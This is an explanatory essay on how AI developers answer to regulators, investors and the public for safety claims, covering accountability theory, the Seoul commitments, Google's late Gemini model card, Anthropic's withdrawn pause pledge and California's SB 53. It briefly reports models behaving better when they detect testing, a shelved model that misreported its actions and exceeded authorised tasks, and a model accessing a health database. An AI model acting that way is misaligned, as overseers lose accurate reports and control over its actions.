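# How AI developers are held answerable to regulators, funders and the public for safety claims

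## What it means to be answerable for a safety claim

Regulators, courts, investors, donors and users rely on what artificial intelligence companies say publicly about the safety of their models. A safety claim is any statement by a developer about a model's risks, safeguards or testing, or about the developer's compliance with its own policy. Accountability for safety claims is the set of laws, contracts and informal pressures through which outsiders can make a developer explain a claim, produce the evidence for it and face consequences if it is false. Most of the public argument concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Laws that single out this group define it by the computing power a company uses in training and by its revenue.

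Suppose a frontier developer releases a model and announces, "Before release we tested whether this model can help a novice make a biological weapon, and we found that it gives no meaningful help." An outsider can check very little of this alone, because the developer chose the test questions, ran them on its own computers and kept the results. The developer also has a good reason for secrecy, since a list of dangerous questions with graded answers would itself be dangerous. Customers and journalists can ask for proof, but the developer can refuse, and a journalist can then report the refusal. A regulator can demand the test records if a statute gives it that power, and a court can order the developer to hand them over once somebody has brought a case that the court will hear. If the claim is false, the developer may face a fine, a court order, the loss of an investor, bad press or no consequence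 at all.

Developers make many of their detailed safety claims in three kinds of document. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. A model report, also called a system card or model card, comes out around the time of a model's release and describes its testing and safeguards. A risk report is a longer argument, with evidence, that the risk from a developer's models is at a stated level.

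### An actor and a forum

Political scientists developed the vocabulary of accountability with ministers and civil servants in mind. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, provides the definition that later work about AI builds on. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question and judge the actor, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum is whoever receives the account, such as a superior, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office.

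The duty to explain in this definition excludes an account that the actor gives only when it feels like it, although Bovens allows the duty to be informal or even self-imposed, as when an organisation volunteers for an audit. The duty to justify excludes propaganda. The account must also go to someone in particular, so Bovens denies that transparency is enough, since an organisation can publish a great deal of information without any particular body scrutinising it. A developer that posts a long model report on its website has been transparent, but it is accountable only if somebody can come back with questions that it has to answer. *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* (Williams, Cloete and colleagues, 2022) makes a related distinction between information that a system's operators "push" out and information that people who want to challenge the system must "pull"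 from them. Pulling lets the questioner, rather than the developer, choose what information to seek.

After questioning the actor, the forum passes judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. These range from fines and criminal penalties to a forced resignation or a damaged public image, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman who exposes bad administration usually cannot correct it, but parliament can press the minister, who can press the agency. The public at large is a weak forum by this standard. Bovens leaves open how far interest groups and citizens' panels count, because they often lack the means to pass judgement or to punish, and because it is not always clear whom the actor is supposed to debate. Actors with several forums also face what he calls the problem of many eyes, in which each forum applies its own criteria, so a safety claim that satisfies an investor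 may not satisfy a regulator.

A developer may also use the word "accountable" to praise itself. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens (2010) treats this as a separate concept, accountability as a virtue, which roughly means a willingness to act openly and fairly. He thinks it is very hard to test because the standards vary with the role, the period and the speaker's politics. Accountability as a mechanism is easier to look for, because one can identify the forum and check what it can do.

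Schedler's *¿Qué es la rendición de cuentas?*, a Spanish reworking of his 1999 essay in English, divides accountability into answerability and enforcement. Answerability is the duty of those in power to inform others about their decisions and to justify them. Enforcement is the capacity to punish those in power when they violate their duties. Within answerability, Schedler separates questions about facts from questions about reasons. Asked about the biological-weapons claim, a developer might have to say which version of the model it tested (a fact) and why it reads a given score as "no meaningful help" (a reason). Schedler regards evasion and untruth as normal, and sees the account as one step in a repeated exchange, in which an unconvincing answer leads to another question.

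Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), carry these ideas over to AI. They define accountability as answerability and name three conditions without which it cannot exist:

- *Authority recognition*: the agent accepts that the forum is entitled to an account. Without this, an agent that reports is merely doing the forum a favour.
- *Interrogation*: the agent is open to scrutiny from outside. An agent that answers only to itself is not accountable.
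- *Limitation of power*: the forum can monitor and evaluate what the agent does, and so keep it from using its power arbitrarily.

Authority recognition is hard to apply to private companies. Novelli and colleagues derive it from delegation, in which citizens give a public servant authority to act for them and the servant accepts that they will ask how it went. Investors and donors have roughly that relation to an AI developer, since they give it money for a purpose, but the general public never delegated anything to it. Bovens points out that many forums, including courts, never delegated anything to the actors who appear before them, so the right to demand an account can come from law instead. Ackerman (2004), in *Accountability & Society*, denies that a forum must stand above the actor at all, because equals can also observe, evaluate and punish one another. Both replies seem right, but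 they help only questioners who have some law or leverage on their side, because a developer loses little by ignoring anyone else.

Novelli and colleagues then describe any accountability relation by seven features, each tied to a question. Applied to the biological-weapons claim, the features are as follows.

| Feature | Question | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | What for? | The release of a general-purpose AI model |
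| Range | About what? | The biological-weapons tests and the decision to release |
| Agent | Who? | The developer, or the executive who approved the release |
| Forum | To whom? | A regulator, a court, investors or the public |
| Standard | According to what? | A statute, the developer's safety framework, or accepted testing practice |
| Process | How? | A demand for records, an outside audit or a lawsuit |
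| Implications | What follows? | A fine, a correction, a delayed release, lost trust, or nothing |

Lindberg (2009), in *Accountability*, argues that accountability requires measurable expectations, since nobody can evaluate conduct without a clear picture of what is acceptable. The claim of "no meaningful help" meets this requirement poorly, because a developer that has not said beforehand which test result would count as meaningful help can fit the phrase to almost any result.

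### Whether accountability needs a sanction

Scholars disagree about whether a developer that explains itself and answers questions is accountable if its audience has no power to punish it.

Bovens holds that the possibility of a sanction, whether or not anyone ever imposes it, separates being held to account from volunteering information. The reason, according to Lindberg, is that without a right to sanction, decision-makers disclose only what they are comfortable disclosing, and so hold themselves to account only as much as they like. Schedler gives the example of Nigeria's Second Republic (1979–1983), where a code of conduct obliged officials to declare their assets. The bureau responsible for checking the declarations never had the staff or money to do so, and the tribunal responsible for punishing violations was never created because the legislature failed to pass the necessary law.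 Bribery, embezzlement and vote-buying ran out of control, and the public's disgust helped to bring on the military coup of 1983. Because checking and punishment both failed, we cannot tell how much harm the missing tribunal did by itself, but the case is still a fair warning about disclosure duties that nobody checks or enforces.

Schedler also makes the best argument against requiring punishment in every case. In his view, full accountability contains information, justification and punishment, but a practice can lack one of these and still qualify. Truth commissions in Chile and South Africa did valuable work in establishing what earlier regimes had done, although the only penalty they could impose was public exposure. Central bankers who accept a duty of accountability take it to mean explaining their decisions in public after making them in private. Insisting on punishment would dismiss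 practices that bring out facts and reasons nobody could otherwise examine. Schedler is stricter about grave offences: if a police officer kills an unarmed prisoner and goes free, he calls a report by the human rights ombudsman "accountability light". Novelli and colleagues also count a regime without enforcement as an accountability regime, though they call it a surrogate. Jane Mansbridge, a political theorist, wants more discussion between representatives and citizens, but as a supplement to the threat of sanction.

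Some of this disagreement is about wording. Bovens prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because he wants to include ombudsmen, who often cannot punish anyone but still secure redress. He also counts bad publicity as a consequence. If bad publicity counts, then a truth commission that names the guilty has already penalised them, and the two camps disagree less than they seem to. But the test then becomes very easy to pass, because nearly every company that speaks in public risks bad publicity.

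Lindberg makes a more useful distinction between punishing an actor for what it did and punishing it for failing to give an account, and he holds that accountability requires only the right to punish the failure to account. His example is again the ombudsman, who typically cannot penalise an office for a bad decision but can go to court if the office withholds information. Under a similar AI law, a regulator could fine a developer for hiding or falsifying test results but could not stop it from releasing the model. The law would then punish a developer that lied about a harmless model but not one that was honest about a dangerous model. Although that may look perverse, there is a good case for starting with such a law, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence, and a forum that cannot punish silence or falsehood will rarely learn whether the developer did anything else worth punishing.

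### Four kinds of safety claim

Before anyone can punish a developer for a false account, somebody has to show that the account was false. How feasible this is depends on the kind of claim the developer made.

Some safety claims state facts about tests, such as "We ran the biological-weapons test on the same version of the model that we released." Such a claim is already true or false when the developer makes it, and anyone allowed to read the dated logs can usually check it. *Accountability in Computer Systems* (Kroll, 2020) treats record-keeping as the practical core of answerability because, without records of how people built a system and how it ran, a developer has nothing to support its answers. A factual claim can also mislead without being false, for instance when a developer runs ten tests and describes only the seven with comfortable results.

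Some safety claims are judgements of risk, such as "The risk that this model will contribute to a mass-casualty attack is low." Logs can't settle whether such a judgement is right. An attack next year would not prove it wrong, because unlikely things happen, and ten years without an attack would not prove it right. The claim can still be false in a narrower sense at the time it is made, if the people who wrote it didn't believe it or if it implies facts that are untrue. For example, a reader who sees "we judge the risk to be low" will reasonably assume that somebody carried out an assessment. Beyond that, a forum has to examine the reasons for the judgement and decide whether a competent person could have found them good enough.

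Some safety claims are promises about future conduct, such as "We will not release a model above this risk level until our safeguards are ready." The developer may later keep, break or withdraw such a promise, but the promise can't misdescribe conduct that hasn't happened yet. It does imply that the developer intends to keep it, which can be false from the start. A later breach is weak evidence of early insincerity, because a company that abandons a commitment under pressure from competitors may have intended to keep it when the commitment was published.

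A statement of compliance, such as "We followed our safety framework in releasing this model," can be false when made, and it is easy to check where the framework is specific. If the framework requires an outside review before release, for example, critics can ask whether the review took place. If it requires "appropriate" safeguards, they have to argue about what the word means rather than what the developer did, and the developer chose the word. Statements of compliance are valuable to critics because they turn old promises, such as a promise to test the model, into claims about what the developer has done.

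Many safety claims mix these kinds of statement. The biological-weapons claim combines a fact, that the developer ran tests, with a judgement, that the model gives no meaningful help. A critic needs to say which part is wrong.

### Internal states and internal workings

Whether a developer believed its own risk judgement, or meant its promise, depends on its internal states, meaning what its people know, believe, intend and do in private. These are easy to confuse with the internal workings of its models, which are the learned parameters and the computations that produce a model's output. Researchers study those workings with technical tools.

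A single episode can raise questions about both the model and its developer. Some models recognise that they are being tested, a tendency known as evaluation awareness, and a model that does so may behave better than it would in ordinary use, which weakens the test as evidence. If investigators want to know whether this happened in a given test, they have to examine the model. They may also need to find out whether the developer's safety team noticed and told the executives, who published the favourable result anyway. Emails, meeting notes and testimony will be better evidence of that than any study of the model's parameters. Kroll observes that where people look tends to depend on their training. Technologists examine the software and the engineering process, while political and legal demands for accountability more often concern the company or agency and its policies.

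It can be hard to attribute what a company knows to any one person. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an organisation's conduct that outsiders cannot tell who did what. Kroll gives the example of the first Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself in 1996 after a software routine crashed 37 seconds into the flight. The board of inquiry spread responsibility across several functions, and no individual or part of the development team bore it directly. Programmers, designers, test engineers and project managers could each have exposed the fault, but each had concentrated on their own part of the project. Knowledge can be scattered in the same way at an AI company. The engineer who saw a test fail may never have read the model report, and the executive who approved the report may never have heard of the failure. Courts and regulators often avoid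 the difficulty by holding the whole organisation to account. That works well enough when a document is missing, but less well when liability depends on whether somebody knew that a statement was false or meant to deceive. Courts have their own tests for those cases.

### Five questions

Cases about safety claims differ in their law, their forum and the kind of claim at issue. Five questions make them comparable:

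1. What did the developer claim? The answer should include which of the four kinds of claim it was, since this decides whether it could have been false when made.
2. To whom did the developer make the claim? A sentence in a blog post and the same sentence in a document for investors may create quite different duties.
3. What could outsiders inspect? This covers documents, test results, models and people, and whether outsiders saw them by right or by the developer's permission.
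4. What sanction was available, and was it for bad conduct or for a bad account?
5. What happened? A heavy penalty in a statute is compatible with a false claim that nobody ever punished.

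## Voluntary promises and public judgement: Google in 2025, Anthropic in 2026

Many of AI developers' safety promises are voluntary, so no regulator can fine a company for breaking them. Developers answer instead to the public, which in practice means the journalists, campaigners, politicians and academics who read the documents closely enough to object. The only sanction is harm to the developer's reputation. Google denied in 2025 that it had broken such a promise, and Anthropic openly withdrew one in 2026.

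### The Seoul commitments

Google's critics relied mainly on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments secured at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen signatories, including Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai.

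In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in full by AGORA, each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. If the company could not stay below them, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Signatories also promised to assess risks before deploying a model and to report its capabilities and limitations publicly.

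Two of the eight commitments concern what companies disclose. The seventh commits a company to tell the public how it is carrying out the first six, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. The company should still share the withheld detail with trusted bodies such as its home government. The eighth commits it to explain how, "if at all", outsiders, including governments, take part in assessing its models.

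The text sets no deadline for a model report and names nobody to judge compliance. Each company decides what is too sensitive to publish. One of the text's three headings calls the signatories "accountable" for developing AI safely, but the commitment under it concerns internal governance and assigning roles. This is closer to what Bovens calls accountability as a virtue than to accountability as a relationship with a forum.

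### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model report, and advertised it as ahead of its rivals on common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". On 2 April a spokesperson told *Fortune* that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The company did not answer when the magazine asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

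On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said the report was missing because the release was "experimental", TIME later recounted. She said Google would publish a model card when it launched the production version. Days earlier, however, Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

Google published the first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gave few details of safety testing and did not mention outside testers. It left the dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether a model could help with, for example, weapons or hacking, to a further report "coming soon". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". According to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn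 and Nolan, 2025), he suggested that Google either had not finished its safety tests when it released the model or was holding back the results until a wider launch. Nobody outside Google could tell whether it had not finished testing or had only failed to report the results. Google called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate".

On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with results from specific evaluations. Google concluded that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking but was not yet dangerous. It now mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. A longer technical report followed in late June.

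The dispute reached British politicians that summer. On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, head of Google's AI division, Google DeepMind. In it, 60 members of the UK parliament, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust' over delayed Gemini*). They asked Google to set a timetable for safety reports, name its outside testers and give the dates of their tests. They also wanted a plain definition of deployment: "when a model is publicly accessible, it is deployed" (PauseAI, 2025).

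Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. It said that its models, including Gemini 2.5, underwent "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". UK AISI is the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body. Google also gave TIME the names of three private testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it acknowledged that it had shared the model with the British institute only after the release on 25 March. The statement was true but misleading, because a reader would naturally assume that the government's experts had looked at the model before the public got it. Google disclosed the timing only because a journalist pressed for it.

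It is less certain that Google broke its word than the letter implied. The Seoul text sets no deadline for a model report, so a three-week delay goes against its spirit but not its wording. Google also says it ran its own tests before release, as the first commitment requires. The charge under the eighth commitment is stronger, because Google declined for months to say whether governments had been involved, even when reporters asked directly. Google had also promised the White House in July 2023 to publish reports, including dangerous-capability evaluations, for major releases more powerful than the current state of the art. Gemini 2.5 Pro fits that description on Google's own account of its performance.

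Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, publishing safety results when it released the model in November 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covered severe risks separately. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, credited Google for the timing but complained that it still had not named the outside testers. In December, Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode in a post about a wider research partnership with the UK AI Security Institute.

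Public criticism may well have brought about this improvement, but California and the European Union had by then adopted rules on safety disclosure, and Google would have had to prepare for those anyway. Criticism also fell unevenly on companies that had behaved alike. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool, as long as Google took to publish its first card, and it published none for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". xAI had released Grok 4 in July and still had not published a report when the letter appeared. We expect a regulator to treat like cases alike, but a campaign group with limited time has to pick a target. Joseph Miller, PauseAI's director in Britain, told TIME that the group had picked Google because DeepMind, which is based in London, was close by.

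### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set out the safeguards that each level of model capability would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in such a case. The commitment did not depend on what other companies did.

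Anthropic dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) presented the third version of the policy as a way to reinforce what had worked and to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, with rules on redaction and outside review. It also has recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix on commitments that relate to competitors. Anthropic gave up a limit on its conduct and took on a fuller duty to explain that conduct. Someone who agrees with Lindberg that accountability requires only a proper account could call this an improvement, but it will much less impress anyone who valued the old policy because it might one day have stopped a dangerous model.

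Anthropic gave its reasons publicly, arguing that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful ones would fall behind. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, adds that the company had expected the industry to agree on the risks, which had not happened. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark Semafor also reported. In a further statement reported by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

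The argument about competitors is serious, because a pause by one company would do little for safety if its customers and researchers moved to a less careful rival. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to stop is most useful when stopping would hurt the developer. If the developer can withdraw the promise as soon as that happens, outsiders have little reason to rely on it. The best defence of Anthropic is that it changed the policy publicly and gave its reasons, when it could have kept the old wording and quietly found that every new model met it.

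The revision may also conflict with what Anthropic signed in Seoul. Anthropic undertook there not to develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed the company's thresholds, with no exception for what competitors do. But the same document allows signatories to change their approach if they publish their reasons, which Anthropic did. Because the text is voluntary, no court or other body has the authority to decide which provision prevails.

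OpenAI had made a similar allowance for competition ten months earlier, in April 2025. Kahn and Nolan reported that it changed its framework so that it would consider releasing a model with a "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. Some experts praised the clarity and others were alarmed.

On 18 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic's revision, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement titled "MisAnthropic", declaring that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the signatories included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and a co-founder of xAI, Igor Babuschkin. Some supporters want AI to advance more slowly and others want it to advance faster. They accused Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win over investors,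 employees and the public while it retreated from earlier commitments. They objected to the end of the pause commitment and to the company's pursuit of AI that improves itself. The Center for AI Safety also alleged that Anthropic had tried to weaken bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight.

Mint's report includes no response from Anthropic. But in October Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had answered a similar list of complaints from the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, including one about the third version of the scaling policy. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety. It had supported California's transparency law and export controls, filtered its models aggressively for biological risks, delayed a model called Mythos, and refused to sell to companies based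 in China. Amodei conceded that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each.

Amodei and the critics could both be right about the facts, because they cite mostly different ones. A company can filter its models for biological risks at considerable expense and also give up its promise to pause. The end of that promise is on record, and Anthropic does not dispute it. The critics also charge that the company trades on a reputation it no longer deserves. That depends partly on what its executives believe and intend, which public statements from either side cannot establish.

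### A release that OpenAI stopped

The case for voluntary standards looks better given what OpenAI did two months before that statement. On 28 September 2026 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests Astra did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke of a "trade-off" in safety and alignment and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

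No regulator had ordered this, and OpenAI gave up the launch of a flagship product shortly before its annual developer conference. That is real evidence that a company's own safety standards can lead it to give up something valuable. It is weaker evidence that a *published* promise can bind a company, because OpenAI set both the bar and the tests, and an outsider could not have predicted from them which models would pass. OpenAI had other reasons for caution. It was already under scrutiny because an experimental model had accessed the database of an Australian health system, and an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a poor product as well as an unsafe one. If OpenAI feared another scandal, concern for its reputation influenced the decision, but we can't tell how much.

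### The White House accord

The day after the Astra announcement, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump has told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign.

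The accord describes four layers of control that each company should have:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent it from hacking into other systems unintentionally;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that problems get fixed;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the safeguards;
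- an independent committee of the board that oversees the controls and receives the reviewers' reports.

This is a sensible design, and a company that adopted all of it would be easier to hold to account than most developers were in 2025. But the auditor's findings would go to the company's own board and would not have to be shared outside the company.

The accord does not oblige anyone to adopt the design. Trump called it "morally binding" and said it had "a tremendous self-policing aspect", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The most useful criticism comes from *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, written for Homeland Security News Wire by a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States for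 security risks. By law, that committee's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The former official points out that the accord's signatories "believe" each company "should" implement the four layers. A government lawyer would strike both words from an agreement because nobody could ever show a breach. The signatories use "will" only for meeting regularly to establish standards and best practices.

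A company that never hires an auditor has therefore not broken the accord, since its chief executive may still believe that it should hire one. So far, the six companies have promised only to hold meetings. Critics can still ask them about the measures in the document, which suggests that lawmakers might later write those measures into law.

### Does reputation discipline developers?

Reputation works as a sanction only if the people whose good opinion a developer needs learn that it broke a promise and then treat it differently. Investors do not seem to have done so in Anthropic's case. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, an essay on a personal blog, sets the company's policy changes beside its valuations. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the pause commitment and $380 billion in the month it dropped the commitment. Three months later it raised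 money at a valuation of $965 billion. When its shares began trading on 19 November, the day after the critics' statement, it was worth roughly $1.5 trillion. These figures show that a developer can give up its best-known safety promise and prosper. They do not prove that investors ignored the broken promise, since Anthropic's value might have risen faster if it had kept the commitment, and the essay does not claim that money caused the policy change. Separate law governs what Anthropic told those investors about safety.

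Case studies can mislead because people write about the scandals. A few researchers have instead tried to score every signatory of a set of promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough attempt in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They examined sixteen companies that had signed the eight commitments the Biden administration obtained from 2023 onwards. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and looked for evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

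The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. Scores also varied widely between promises.

| What the companies promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 |
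| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Share safety information with government | 2 |
| Run adversarial tests on all the named risks | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Every company reported its models' capabilities, which is also how companies advertise them. Compliance was much worse on the security of model weights, the files of learned parameters that would let a thief run the model. Eleven companies scored zero there, and the average was 17% according to the paper's abstract. (The results section gives 22.9%, but that can't be right if eleven companies scored zero and none scored above 67%.)

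These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence, which the companies had never promised to publish except under the commitment on public reporting. A company may protect its model weights well and have good reason not to describe how. A score can also be too high, because the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when the company undermined it elsewhere. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its work with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material.

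Concern for reputation is one possible explanation for the differences between companies. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of the leading developers, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. The members are among the developers that journalists watch most closely, so they have the most to lose from a bad story. But they also have large safety and policy staffs, and some of the commitments suit them better than they suit firms that mostly don't build models. We can't separate these explanations without knowing what the companies would have done if they had signed nothing. The evidence for Google's 77% also ends three months before the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a report.

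The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easier to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies with published policies in December 2025, about ten months after the deadline. Ten of the sixteen original signatories are on the list. The other six are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. They got far less criticism for publishing no framework than Google did for publishing a model card three weeks late, which suggests that public attention depends more on a company's prominence than on the size of its lapse.

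Comparisons of outside testing are more substantive. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), part of a safety index by an advocacy group, records which organisations tested a company's model, what version they saw and what they looked for. According to its entry for Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute had access to an early snapshot and Apollo Research had access to a snapshot from before deployment. The parliamentarians would have had much less to ask about if Google had published the same details in April 2025.

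Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as fulfilment, and suggest that companies report on each promise about six months after making it. For the six companies that signed the White House accord, that report would be due at the end of March 2027, but the accord does not require one.

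## California's transparency law and the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

California has turned some of these voluntary promises into legal duties. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. The act took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and avoid misleading anyone about it, and it lets the state's Attorney General seek fines from those that fail to comply. By the second week of February 2026, a watchdog group was accusing OpenAI of violating SB 53.

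### What the Act requires

SB 53 applies to frontier models, which the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or begun to, is a frontier developer. The Act's main duties apply only to *large* frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. When Newsom signed the Act, the San Francisco Public Press counted five companies that it covered: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

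The computing power used to train a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a briefing for legislators on the bill, says developers may need less computing power to build a dangerous model as training becomes more efficient. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must advise each year on whether to change the law's definitions, but only the Legislature can change them.

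A large frontier developer has four main duties.

| Duty | Deadline | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Review every year; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | The public, apart from redactions |
| Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model | Before or at release | The public, apart from redactions |
| Report critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, an authority such as the police |
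| Summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal deployment | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |

The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control.

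The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of model weights. The Act lets the developer choose the thresholds and safeguards. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, gives two reasons for this. Companies have much of the expertise, and AI changes so quickly that early rules may turn out badly. California therefore lets developers design their own practices, requires them to disclose the evidence and relies on government bodies to check it.

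A developer can also rewrite its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change. The public may therefore learn of a change only after the developer has acted on it. A developer could drop a pledge like Anthropic's promise to pause without breaking the Act.

The duty to publish a report at release is firmer. If it had applied in March 2025, Google would have struggled to release Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Under the Act, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available for others to use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google might have tried to claim that exception for its "experimental" release, but the public already had access.

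Outsiders will learn much less about incidents and internal deployment, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual account of incidents, but it may include only anonymous, aggregated information. Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The Act gives no official an automatic right to read that text, whereas SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General request it.

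### False statements and fines

The law bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such a statement about their compliance with their own frameworks. Both bans exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

The exemption applies only if the developer's statement was both reasonable and made in good faith. Suppose a developer announces that its model gives novices no meaningful help with biological weapons, but its safety team's logs show that it does. If the executives behind the announcement had read the logs, they did not act in good faith. If they never asked about the test results, they may have been sincere, but the announcement was hardly reasonable. An investigator can often judge reasonableness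 from the test records, but good faith depends on what people at the company believed. The Act does not specify who has to prove good faith.

A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty applies if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident or fails to comply with its framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Smaller frontier developers also have duties under the Act, but the penalty clause does not cover them. The Act does not give anyone the power to halt a release.

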